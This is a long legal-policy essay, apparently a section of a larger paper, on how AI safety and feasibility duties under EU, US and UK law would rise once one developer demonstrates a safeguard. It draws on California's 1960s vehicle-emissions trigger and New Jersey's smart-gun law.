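The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its most detailed duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, grades students, judges who gets credit or keeps certain regulated products safe. *Article 9* contains the main safety duty. Providers, the Act's term for developers, must design their systems to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible". They must add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable".

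The first draft was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, objected that this left no room to consider cost and was too vague to be workable. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness. The final text, a compromise, replaces "possible" with "technically feasible" and covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or by giving users adequate information.

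Whether cost counts under Article 9 is unclear. The clause on technical feasibility doesn't mention it, although the Act's rule on marking AI-generated content does. In the Cotton Dust case, Justice Brennan reasoned from a similar contrast that Congress said so when it wanted costs weighed against benefits. A developer could reply that the word "reasonably" makes cost relevant. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* supports that reading to some extent, since it links the Act's idea of risk to proportionality and to the British principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable.

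If one developer shows that it can steer its models, other developers' duties under Article 9 would probably increase, but slowly. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and a safeguard that one company has just announced is not yet generally acknowledged. Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and xAI published no such tests for its repairs to Grok.

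The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a developer that retrains its model every few months may not keep the exemption for long. Even if the rules had been in force, Article 9 would probably not have covered Adam Raine's conversations, since a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people confide in it.

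### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines that define these terms in unusual detail.

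A method is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology and engineering practices, within the architecture concerned. The guidelines call this "an objective notion" that doesn't depend on a particular company's resources. A small developer therefore can't argue that a method is infeasible for lack of staff. But no provider has to use a method that is still undeveloped or not available on the market, so Article 50 is not a technology-forcing standard.

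The guidelines define the state of the art as a stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that the field accepts as good practice. It doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. As practice develops, providers must update their methods "in a timely and proportionate manner".

If one company invented a watermark that survives cropping and compression, its rivals would have to adopt it, or something as good, only once it was available to them and the field had accepted it. If the inventor kept the method secret, its rivals could argue that it was never available.

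Cost can also excuse a provider when it would be disproportionate to a marginal gain. For example, a car's built-in navigation system may use weaker marks because its output stays inside the car and is unlikely to deceive anyone. The Commission expects more of most other systems. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the Commission has not found any single marking technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several.

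Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Providers can follow a code of practice on marking. Those that don't must show that their own methods are equally adequate, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

### The ban on undressing tools

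The EU's newest rule comes closest to the argument from quick fixes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the AI Act six months after the Grok scandal. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

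A system built for this purpose is banned outright. Any other system is banned only if such images are both a foreseeable and a reproducible result of using it without significant technical modification, and if it also lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" that reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others.

The regulation's preamble lists possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. These cover almost every point at which a developer can steer a model. The preamble treats measures as adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. A provider therefore has to match the effective measures its competitors use and show that they work on its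 own system.

Under this rule, xAI's decision in January to limit Grok's image tool to paying subscribers would probably have been inadequate if subscribers could still reliably obtain such images. The regulation makes some allowance for open-weight models by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the particular system, including the way its developer released it. Companies that keep control of a system may have to monitor misuse and act on reports.

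Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission enforces the new ban for systems embedded in very large platforms, as Grok is in X. The legislators cited the harm and how widely people were using these tools as their reasons for acting, and did not cite any developer's quick repair.

### The most capable models

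Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The article has no exception for infeasibility.

Providers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice* (2025) of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, although this is not conclusive proof. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected that chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

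The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The guidelines on marking define "state of the art" in almost the opposite way, as what the field already accepts.

The difference would matter if a developer announced a monitor that blocked far more requests for help with biological weapons than any earlier one. The monitor could be state of the art under the code's definition as soon as it was shown to work, but under the other definition only once it had gained acceptance. The ban on undressing tools doesn't specify which definition it uses, so a company accused of breaking it will presumably argue for the one that requires acceptance.

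The code's preamble says that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must be able to justify their choice if the AI Office asks. If one developer shows that a more advanced method works, the others may therefore at least have to explain why they don't use it.

The AI Office is also well placed to notice such a demonstration. Signatories send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, so it can compare companies that keep their methods secret from one another. Confidentiality rules limit what it can share, but it can still ask a company why its safeguard performs worse than another company's.

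The code requires more evidence than the public record of quick fixes could provide. Developers must test their safeguards against deliberate attack, consider how far people have already got round them, and estimate how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The preamble also states that a precise safeguard, which blocks help with weapons but not useful medical research, takes more effort than a blunt one and counts as progress in the state of the art.

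The code always covers four risks: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The duty to people in distress is weaker, because the code mentions public mental health only as an example for companies to consider when they look for further systemic risks. A company might conclude that its chatbot poses none.

### Enforcement in the EU so far

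The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission says the office prefers to start with technical discussions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October, Euronews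 described such incidents as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

These steps are questions and warnings, so they don't yet show how the AI Office will interpret "state of the art". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) dates the Commission's investigation of X over Grok's images to January. That investigation instead falls under the Digital Services Act, which calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

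### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

A maker has a defence if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't plead that its own staff didn't know. The defence depends on whether the fault could be discovered, not whether the maker could fix it. A published description of the fault therefore damages the defence more than proof that a rival can steer its model. OpenAI's 2025 warning that safeguards can weaken in long conversations is such a description, so any developer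 that later sells a chatbot with this fault will struggle to claim that nobody could have known.

The directive also extends responsibility beyond the day of sale. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under its control. Developers that run their models on their own servers keep that control for as long as the service exists, so they are responsible for failing to make a change needed for safety. Control is harder to establish for a downloaded open-weight model.

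But a demonstration by one company doesn't settle a claim against another. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one, or a better version of the same product, is already on the market or is released later. A claimant can use a rival's safeguard to argue about how much safety the public is entitled to expect, but must still show that the defendant's product fell short of it.

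### American statutes

The main American laws on advanced models require disclosure but don't set a required level of safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", among other standards. If one developer proves that a safeguard works, the others may eventually have to explain how they treat it, but they don't have to adopt it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

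The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying those words could have asked what other developers had achieved. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law relies on published safety plans and on reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

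Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has barred operators from letting "companion chatbots" talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. The law defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may cover ChatGPT.

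The law sets no minimum success rate for the protocol. A company whose chatbot recommends a crisis line and then continues a dangerous conversation could claim to have complied. The Raines say something similar happened to their son. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Another developer's demonstration would matter more here, because judges can compare the operator's measures with those others have shown to be possible. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

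SB 942, California's law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio, most resembles a feasibility standard. It requires a hidden mark that identifies the provider and the system as far as this is "technically feasible and reasonable". The mark must be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, extremely difficult to remove. The law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and California delayed its start to August 2026, the month the EU's marking rule took effect. A new technique that made marks harder to remove would raise the duty, though a provider could object that the industry had not yet accepted it.

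President Trump's July 2025 order on government purchasing, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, comes closest to assuming that developers can steer their models. It tells agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models, and says developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and attributes those changes to how the developer trained the model.

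The order makes sense only if a company can choose and remove its model's slant, but it instructs officials to "account for technical limitations" when they write the detailed rules. It also lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply with it, the vendor must pay to decommission the model. Supporters of a stricter safety duty can fairly point out that the government already assumes this control in its contracts. But the order is weak evidence about harder tasks, such as making a chatbot safe for a suicidal teenager.

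### Proposals for a chatbot duty of care

Several American proposals would go beyond disclosure. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over unsafe designs. Senator Marsha Blackburn's framework for a national AI law, published that December, would give developers a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Such a duty would demand more as industry practice improved, since a jury could ask why the defendant had left out a safeguard that its competitors used.

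California's AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and several other harms. No developer has shown that its chatbot could never do this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Technology trade groups had lobbied hard against it. Some of the bill's supporters would have accepted a ban, but a ban would have withdrawn the product from children rather than tested how well developers can steer it.

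Companies have since tried to influence the wording of such rules as well as to stop them. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, were preparing rival California ballot measures on chatbot safety until they merged them in January 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. A federal law that replaced the state rules could set a higher duty than SB 53 or remove the duties in SB 243.

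### Message scanning in Britain

Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. This power depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to work satisfactorily. Ofcom can also order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain such technology, which makes the power partly technology-forcing.

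Signal and WhatsApp objected, saying they would rather lose their British users than weaken their end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The government insisted that its policy had not changed, and Parliament left the power in the act. The statement reassures companies about how the government understood the power in 2023, but it doesn't bind a later government as words in the statute would.

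If one company built and demonstrated an accurate scanner for encrypted messages, Ofcom could accredit it and order other services to use it, provided this was necessary and proportionate. A company that opposes scanning therefore has a strong reason not to build one. In 2021, Apple announced a system for checking photos on people's phones before upload. It abandoned the plan the next year and later warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others.

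The act's general duties on illegal content are less absolute. They require "proportionate" measures and take account of a company's size and capacity, unlike the EU's guidelines on marking. The act was written for platforms and search engines and does not clearly cover every chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### The texts compared

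| Law | Main wording | Who decides | Does cost count? | Does the standard rise with practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risk "in as far as technically feasible" | Provider first, then regulators | Unclear | Yes, once the practice is generally acknowledged |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Technically feasible marks, given the state of the art | Provider first, then regulators | Yes | Yes, once the field accepts the practice |
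| AI Act, ban on undressing tools | "Reasonable and adequate" safety measures | National authorities or the Commission | Probably, through "reasonable" | Yes, and the provider must also show results |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | Mitigate systemic risk, often with at least the state of the art | AI Office | Not mentioned, but measures must be proportionate to the risk | Yes, and potentially at once |
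| Product Liability Directive | Defence if nobody could have discovered the defect | National courts | Not in this defence | Yes for knowledge of defects; a better rival product is not enough |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | Left to the developer | Only through what the framework must discuss |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Developer, with state oversight | Left to the developer | Only slightly |
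| California SB 243 | Maintain a suicide protocol; "reasonable measures" for minors | Courts | Probably, for "reasonable measures" | Yes for "reasonable measures", doubtful for the protocol |
| California SB 942 | Marks as far as "technically feasible" | Public lawyers and courts | Partly, through "reasonable" | Yes, through accepted industry standards |
| Federal procurement order | Neutral models, allowing for "technical limitations" | Federal agencies | Not mentioned | Only if agencies update their terms |
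| Online Safety Act, section 121 | Accredited technology or "best endeavours" to develop it | Ofcom, under accuracy standards that ministers approve | Yes, through proportionality | Yes, once the technology is accredited |

A developer's demonstration that it can steer its models has the most direct effect in the EU, particularly under the code and the new ban. It has almost no effect under the American laws on the largest models. Legislators in California and New York would have to enact a standard that can become stricter in response to such proof before it could raise developers' duties there.

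### A lever over what models say

A law that requires developers to steer their models also gives officials a reason to tell them what the models should say. The federal procurement order shows how readily a government can extend its demands from safety to opinion. That same month, July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare recent presidents on antisemitism. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go much further and require services to uphold "core socialist values".

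This worry is more serious because xAI changed Grok's political answers within days, and its published prompts did not show every instruction behind the Hitler posts. A government could privately pressure a company into making similar changes, and users might never learn of them. Broad legal categories add to the danger. The EU's code tells companies to consider risks from "radicalising, or false content" when they look for systemic risks, and an official with the power to recall a model could apply those words to many kinds of content.

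Defenders of a safety duty can answer that developers can already steer their models, whether or not the law requires it, and that the Trump administration wrote its order without any general safety duty to build on. Refusing to protect suicidal users would not stop a government from demanding friendlier answers about its president. This is a good reply to the claim that safety duties create the power to steer models, but it doesn't fully meet the concern. A later government would inherit a regulator that can inspect models, order changes and impose fines, and could use it to pressure developers more easily than by sending a threatening letter.

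Narrow drafting is a better answer. The EU's legislators acknowledged that the ban on undressing tools interferes with freedom of expression and defended it as closely tailored. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and excludes cartoonish depictions. An official would struggle to use it to change what a chatbot says about an election. A duty to withhold instructions for suicide is also hard to use for political ends, while a duty to prevent "harmful manipulation" is much easier to stretch.

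In the United States, the First Amendment would also restrict a law that told private developers which opinions their models could express. It gives less protection against government purchasing rules, because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys. Those rules can also affect other users, since a large customer can influence the version everyone uses. Legislators could reduce the risk of governments controlling models' opinions by making regulators publish every change they order to a model's behaviour, except for details that would help attackers. Courts and journalists could then check whether an order concerned a danger or an opinion.

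## When a demonstration triggers a duty

Premise 4 is that a stricter duty would not destroy the ability or the openness it relies on. This is hard to test under most feasibility standards, because a demonstration changes the duty slowly and only through the judgment of officials. Two American states instead passed laws under which a demonstration would trigger the duty automatically. California required exhaust controls on new cars once its regulators had certified two devices that worked. The state got its controls, but the companies that had proved them possible gained almost nothing. New Jersey planned to restrict handgun sales after a single "smart gun" reached a dealer, but the restriction never took effect.

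### California's two-device rule

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943, and research in the 1950s traced much of the problem to car exhaust. In 1953 the county's lawyer advised that requiring an emissions-control device before a satisfactory one was on the market would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void", according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions law. In 1959 state health officials published limits that would cut a typical car's hydrocarbons by 80% and its carbon monoxide by 60%, but the limits were not yet binding.

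A 1960 California statute made pollution-control devices mandatory on new vehicles once the state had certified enough of them. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) explains that the programme would cover new vehicles across the state within one year after the board had certified at least two devices, regardless of who made them.

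The prospect of a compulsory market attracted outside suppliers. Four partnerships applied for certification in 1961 and together spent some $20 million on their devices, according to Time's *Autos*. Three had developed catalytic converters, and the fourth an afterburner that burned the fumes at very high temperatures. The makers estimated that the devices would cost about £18 to £43 installed, or roughly $50 to $120 at the time, according to Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*.

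In January 1964 a committee of the carmakers' trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, adopted the goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. On 9 March the committee's secretary, William Sherman, wrote that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies would probably have to say there was "not enough engineering time" to fit them to the 1966 models. Until then, he advised, they should "shrug it off or ignore it". The association announced its 1967 goal the next day. Sherman had prepared the claim of infeasibility three months before the board's approval.

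On 17 June 1964 the board approved all four outside devices, so the duty would apply to the 1966 models. Eight weeks later, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that most of their 1966 cars would comply.

The carmakers complied with their own systems. General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers compiled for a later case, reprints the board's decisions. Chrysler applied for certification in July 1963 with its "Cleaner Air Package", which used a leaner fuel mixture and different spark timing. Ford applied on 1 September 1964 and General Motors on 5 October, both with a pump that forced air into the hot exhaust to burn the leftover fuel. Engineers from both companies had described this method at a conference in March 1962. The board exempted only about 2% of 1966 vehicles, because it found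 no practical way to control them.

The trigger therefore led the carmakers to act. Two of them had started on a solution by 1962 but sought approval only after outsiders had made the duty unavoidable.

### What happened to the suppliers

None of the four approved devices ever went into new cars. The carmakers had some respectable reasons. The board's staff recommended the afterburner but noted that its makers had not provided adequate data on its durability beyond 12,000 miles. In 1965 the legislature also dropped the requirement that owners service their exhaust controls every year. The board doubted that the suppliers' devices would still meet the limits after a year without servicing, and in September it restricted their certificates.

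The carmakers' systems also deteriorated with use. Ate Up With Motor reports that in state tests of 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one limit, and cars with higher mileage did worse. Time reported a more favourable result from the same board, whose tests of 404 new models found that the equipment removed 70% of the smog-causing gases. Both results can be right, since average emissions can fall sharply while many cars still exceed a limit.

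Suppliers might have sold devices for older cars instead, but the legislature capped the installed price at $65. Louis Fuller, Los Angeles County's air pollution officer, told legislators in March 1966 that the one approved device for used cars cost about $85 to $90. Another supplier, Norris-Thermador, could apparently meet the cap, but Fuller said it was reluctant to invest "some millions of dollars" in production without knowing what the legislature would do next.

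By 1967 the state health department thought that the rejection of outside technology had "removed much of the stimulus" for carmakers to develop their own devices. California had relied on outsiders to prove what was feasible but had given them no share of the benefit. Investors who saw this would have had little reason to pay for the next demonstration.

### The suit over an agreement to wait

In January 1969 the US Justice Department brought a civil antitrust suit against the four carmakers and their association. It alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from others. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports the government's claim that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and had given way only because companies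 outside the industry had developed similar devices.

Much of the case concerned a 1955 agreement under which the carmakers shared their pollution patents without royalties. Such an agreement can spread a good invention quickly, but it also means the company that invents something gains no lead over its rivals. The government alleged that the carmakers had also agreed on when to introduce each device. Minutes from January 1958 record the association's engineering committee endorsing "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers" when Chrysler supplied Los Angeles County with cars fitted with its new system.

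The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. Lloyd Cutler, the lawyer for the carmakers' association, told the court he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem.

No court decided who was right. A grand jury had spent 18 months on the matter without returning an indictment, and the two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. The carmakers admitted nothing but accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to, which ended the patent agreement and barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Los Angeles County, several states and others asked to join the case, hoping to force a trial or an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for damages. Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District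 Court for the Central District of California refused them and approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

Many states and cities then sued on their own. According to The Pop History Dig, a popular history site, a judge dismissed 34 of 38 such cases in October 1973 because he thought antitrust law gave him no power to make carmakers solve the smog problem. The site also reports that in 1971 Phil Burton, a California congressman, published an internal Justice Department memorandum that had recommended criminal charges and detailed the carmakers' delaying tactics.

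Prosecutors chose the evidence in the memorandum, and nobody cross-examined the people it quoted. Even so, the dates in the board's records fit the government's account well. The carmakers had been aiming for 1967, but 1966 became possible within eight weeks of the outsiders winning approval.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, is meant to fire only for an authorised user. Supporters hope it will prevent accidents with children, some suicides and the use of stolen weapons. New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 required the state's attorney general to report every six months on whether such guns were available. They would count as available once a manufacturer had delivered one production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States. About three years after the attorney general reported that they were available, New Jersey dealers would be allowed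 to sell only personalised handguns, with exceptions for the police and a few others.

In early 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell its iP1 pistol in the United States. The pistol fired only when it was within about ten inches of a wristwatch that unlocked it by radio. A gun club near Los Angeles appeared ready to sell it, but after gun owners reacted angrily, the club denied having offered it. That spring Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, announced that he would stock the pistol. He supported gun rights and thought people should be free to buy it. He received death threats and dropped the plan almost at once.

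Many of the protesters were concerned about New Jersey, where a delivery to a Maryland shop could have restricted what people were allowed to buy. The National Rifle Association said it opposed only laws requiring smart guns, not the guns themselves. Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had sponsored the 2002 law, offered to seek its repeal if the association agreed not to obstruct the technology.

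In November 2014 New Jersey's acting attorney general, John Jay Hoffman, found that the iP1 did not trigger the law. The law defined a personalised handgun as one that only an authorised user could fire, but anyone could fire the iP1 while the watch was close enough. A child who grabbed the pistol from a parent wearing the watch could have fired it.

New Jersey replaced the law in July 2019. A state commission now sets performance standards for personalised handguns and keeps a list of approved models. Once the first model is on the list, every dealer must offer at least one approved model, but customers can still buy ordinary handguns.

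Critics of the 2002 law blame the mandate for the iP1's failure, because the law made the arrival of one optional product a threat to every handgun buyer in the state. Others blame the pistol itself. The pistol and its watch cost about $1,800, several times the price of an ordinary handgun of the same small calibre, and reviewers complained that it was slow to set up and sometimes failed to fire. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed that he could fire it without the watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets against it. He could also stop the owner from firing it by jamming its radio.

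The shops backed out before customers could find the pistol unreliable, so the mandate better explains their decision. The pistol would probably have sold poorly anyway because of its faults. Colt had also developed and abandoned a smart gun in the late 1990s, before New Jersey passed its law, so the technology had difficulties apart from the mandate. In 2023, four years after the repeal, the American company Biofire began taking orders for a handgun that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. That fits the case against the mandate, but sensors had also improved a great deal by then.

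### Who gains by showing what is possible

The incentives in both states come down to a simple comparison. A company gains by demonstrating a capability if

B + R > C

where B is what it earns from the demonstration in sales and reputation, R is what it gains because the new duty burdens its rivals, and C is what the duty costs the company itself.

Suppose a duty would cost two carmakers $30 million each, and being first to show a device is worth $10 million in publicity. If we leave R aside, neither will show one. A third carmaker has a method that would cost it only $5 million, so it gains $5 million by going ahead. Its rivals would then lose $60 million between them, so they have a strong reason to persuade it to wait. An outside supplier bears no duty. If it expects $50 million in sales from the new market and must spend $20 million on development, it will show its device to anyone who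 will certify it.

These figures are invented, but they match the behaviour in California. Ford and General Motors held back, Chrysler kept breaking ranks with its inexpensive package, and the suppliers applied as soon as they could. The trigger worked because an agreement among the carmakers could not bind the suppliers.

Armatix was also an outsider and had a strong incentive to sell its pistol. The pistol failed to reach the market because Armatix depended on dealers, who depended on customers whom the duty would have burdened. A law that lets outsiders trigger a duty can therefore still fail if the people who stand to lose from the duty can punish those outsiders.

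A company in the carmakers' position can avoid triggering a duty by keeping a working method secret, not developing one, or agreeing with its rivals to wait. Not developing a method does the most damage because there is then nothing to recover by subpoena.

A company can also demonstrate a cheap fix in the hope of avoiding demands for a more expensive one. In November 1959, days before California announced its exhaust limits, the carmakers promised to fit all new California cars with a valve that returned leaking gases to the engine, at about $10 a car. A research director at American Motors wrote privately that the announcement was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". General Motors then presented a study attributing 40% of a car's hydrocarbons to this leak, while other experts put the share at 10% to 15%. A developer that publicises an overnight change to a system prompt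 may similarly draw attention away from retraining that would take months.

### Where AI companies and researchers stand

| Who | What a demonstration brings them | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that would need costly retraining | A heavier duty | Ford and General Motors |
| A developer that already has the safeguard, or can add it cheaply | Praise, and a heavier duty for its rivals | Chrysler |
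| A company that sells filters, monitoring or age checks | New customers, if developers buy from outsiders | The catalytic converter makers |
| A university researcher | Credit for the publication and no duty | None close |
| A safety researcher employed by a developer | Credit for the researcher, a possible duty for the employer | The carmakers' engineers |
| Users who want fewer restrictions | A less useful product | New Jersey's handgun buyers |

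A developer can move from one row to another. OpenAI was ahead of most companies when it published figures on conversations with people in distress, and it might have welcomed a rule that required others to catch up. If a rival later did much better, OpenAI would have an expensive gap to close.

Safety researchers inside AI companies produce much of the best evidence on steering, including Anthropic's experiments on training Claude with ethical dilemmas and OpenAI's tests of whether alignment training generalises. They usually need their employer's permission to publish. If the law gave a company a new duty after every successful experiment, the company's lawyers would have reason to review each paper, and they would find failed experiments easiest to approve. Outsiders would then underestimate what developers can do. University researchers avoid this pressure, but many need a developer's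 cooperation to study its strongest models.

There is some evidence that AI developers have less incentive to hide than the carmakers did. The Raines took GPT-4o's poor scores in long conversations from a document that OpenAI had published voluntarily. While their suit was pending, OpenAI also published its estimates for the October 2025 update. Reassuring customers, journalists and regulators apparently mattered more to the company than the legal risk.

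This evidence is limited because nobody outside the companies knows which results they chose not to publish. American law also attached very few duties to such results in 2025, so OpenAI's openness does not show how it would behave if each result it published could raise the legal minimum. The EU's code of practice comes closer to making such results trigger duties, so its signatories have a reason to hope that nobody advances the state of the art very far.

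Premise 4 is therefore doubtful if the duty rises automatically whenever a developer reports success, but much less doubtful if the duty would rise whether or not the developer reports anything.

### Keeping disclosure worthwhile

One remedy is to give companies credit for disclosure, as a well-established scheme in American aviation does for pilots. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI regulator could likewise reduce fines for a developer that promptly reported a weakness, or give it longer to meet a stricter standard that resulted from its own research. The credit should reduce only penalties owed to the state, because reducing compensation would shift the cost of disclosure to injured people.

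Legislators could also base the trigger on results from outsiders, as California did in practice. Developers would then gain much less from secrecy, because hiding one method doesn't stop a supplier from proving that another works. The regulator has to test performance before the duty applies, which New Jersey's law did not require; it counted a gun as available whether or not it was reliable. The outsiders also need a reward that does not depend on the companies they are embarrassing. A government could offer a prize for a filter that passes its tests, or promise to buy the filter for its own chatbots. Developers would have to give accredited outsiders access to the inside of their models, or the trigger would cover only safeguards that suppliers can attach from outside.

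A third approach is to protect research by statute. For a year or two, publishing an experimental method would not count as proof that the publisher should have deployed it. The evidence rule on later repairs offers similar protection and has the same drawback, which is that some injured people lose useful evidence. The protection should therefore cover methods but not knowledge of danger. A developer that learned its chatbot was encouraging suicide should not be able to keep that finding out of evidence by calling it research.

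Developers also need to know which kinds of cooperation are lawful. The later version of the carmakers' decree, the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), sets a sensible rule. It allowed the companies to do otherwise lawful joint research on pollution controls but barred any agreement "to delay installation" or to restrict each company's own decision about dates. AI developers could share tests and methods on the same terms, as long as none promised the others to hold back a safeguard.

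The size of the duty also matters. Under New Jersey's 2002 law, the first sale of a smart gun would have triggered a near-total ban on selling ordinary handguns, so opponents had good reason to fight that sale. The 2019 law requires each dealer to stock one approved smart gun. An AI law could likewise begin by requiring developers to offer a proven safeguard as an option, for example to parents, before making it compulsory for everyone.

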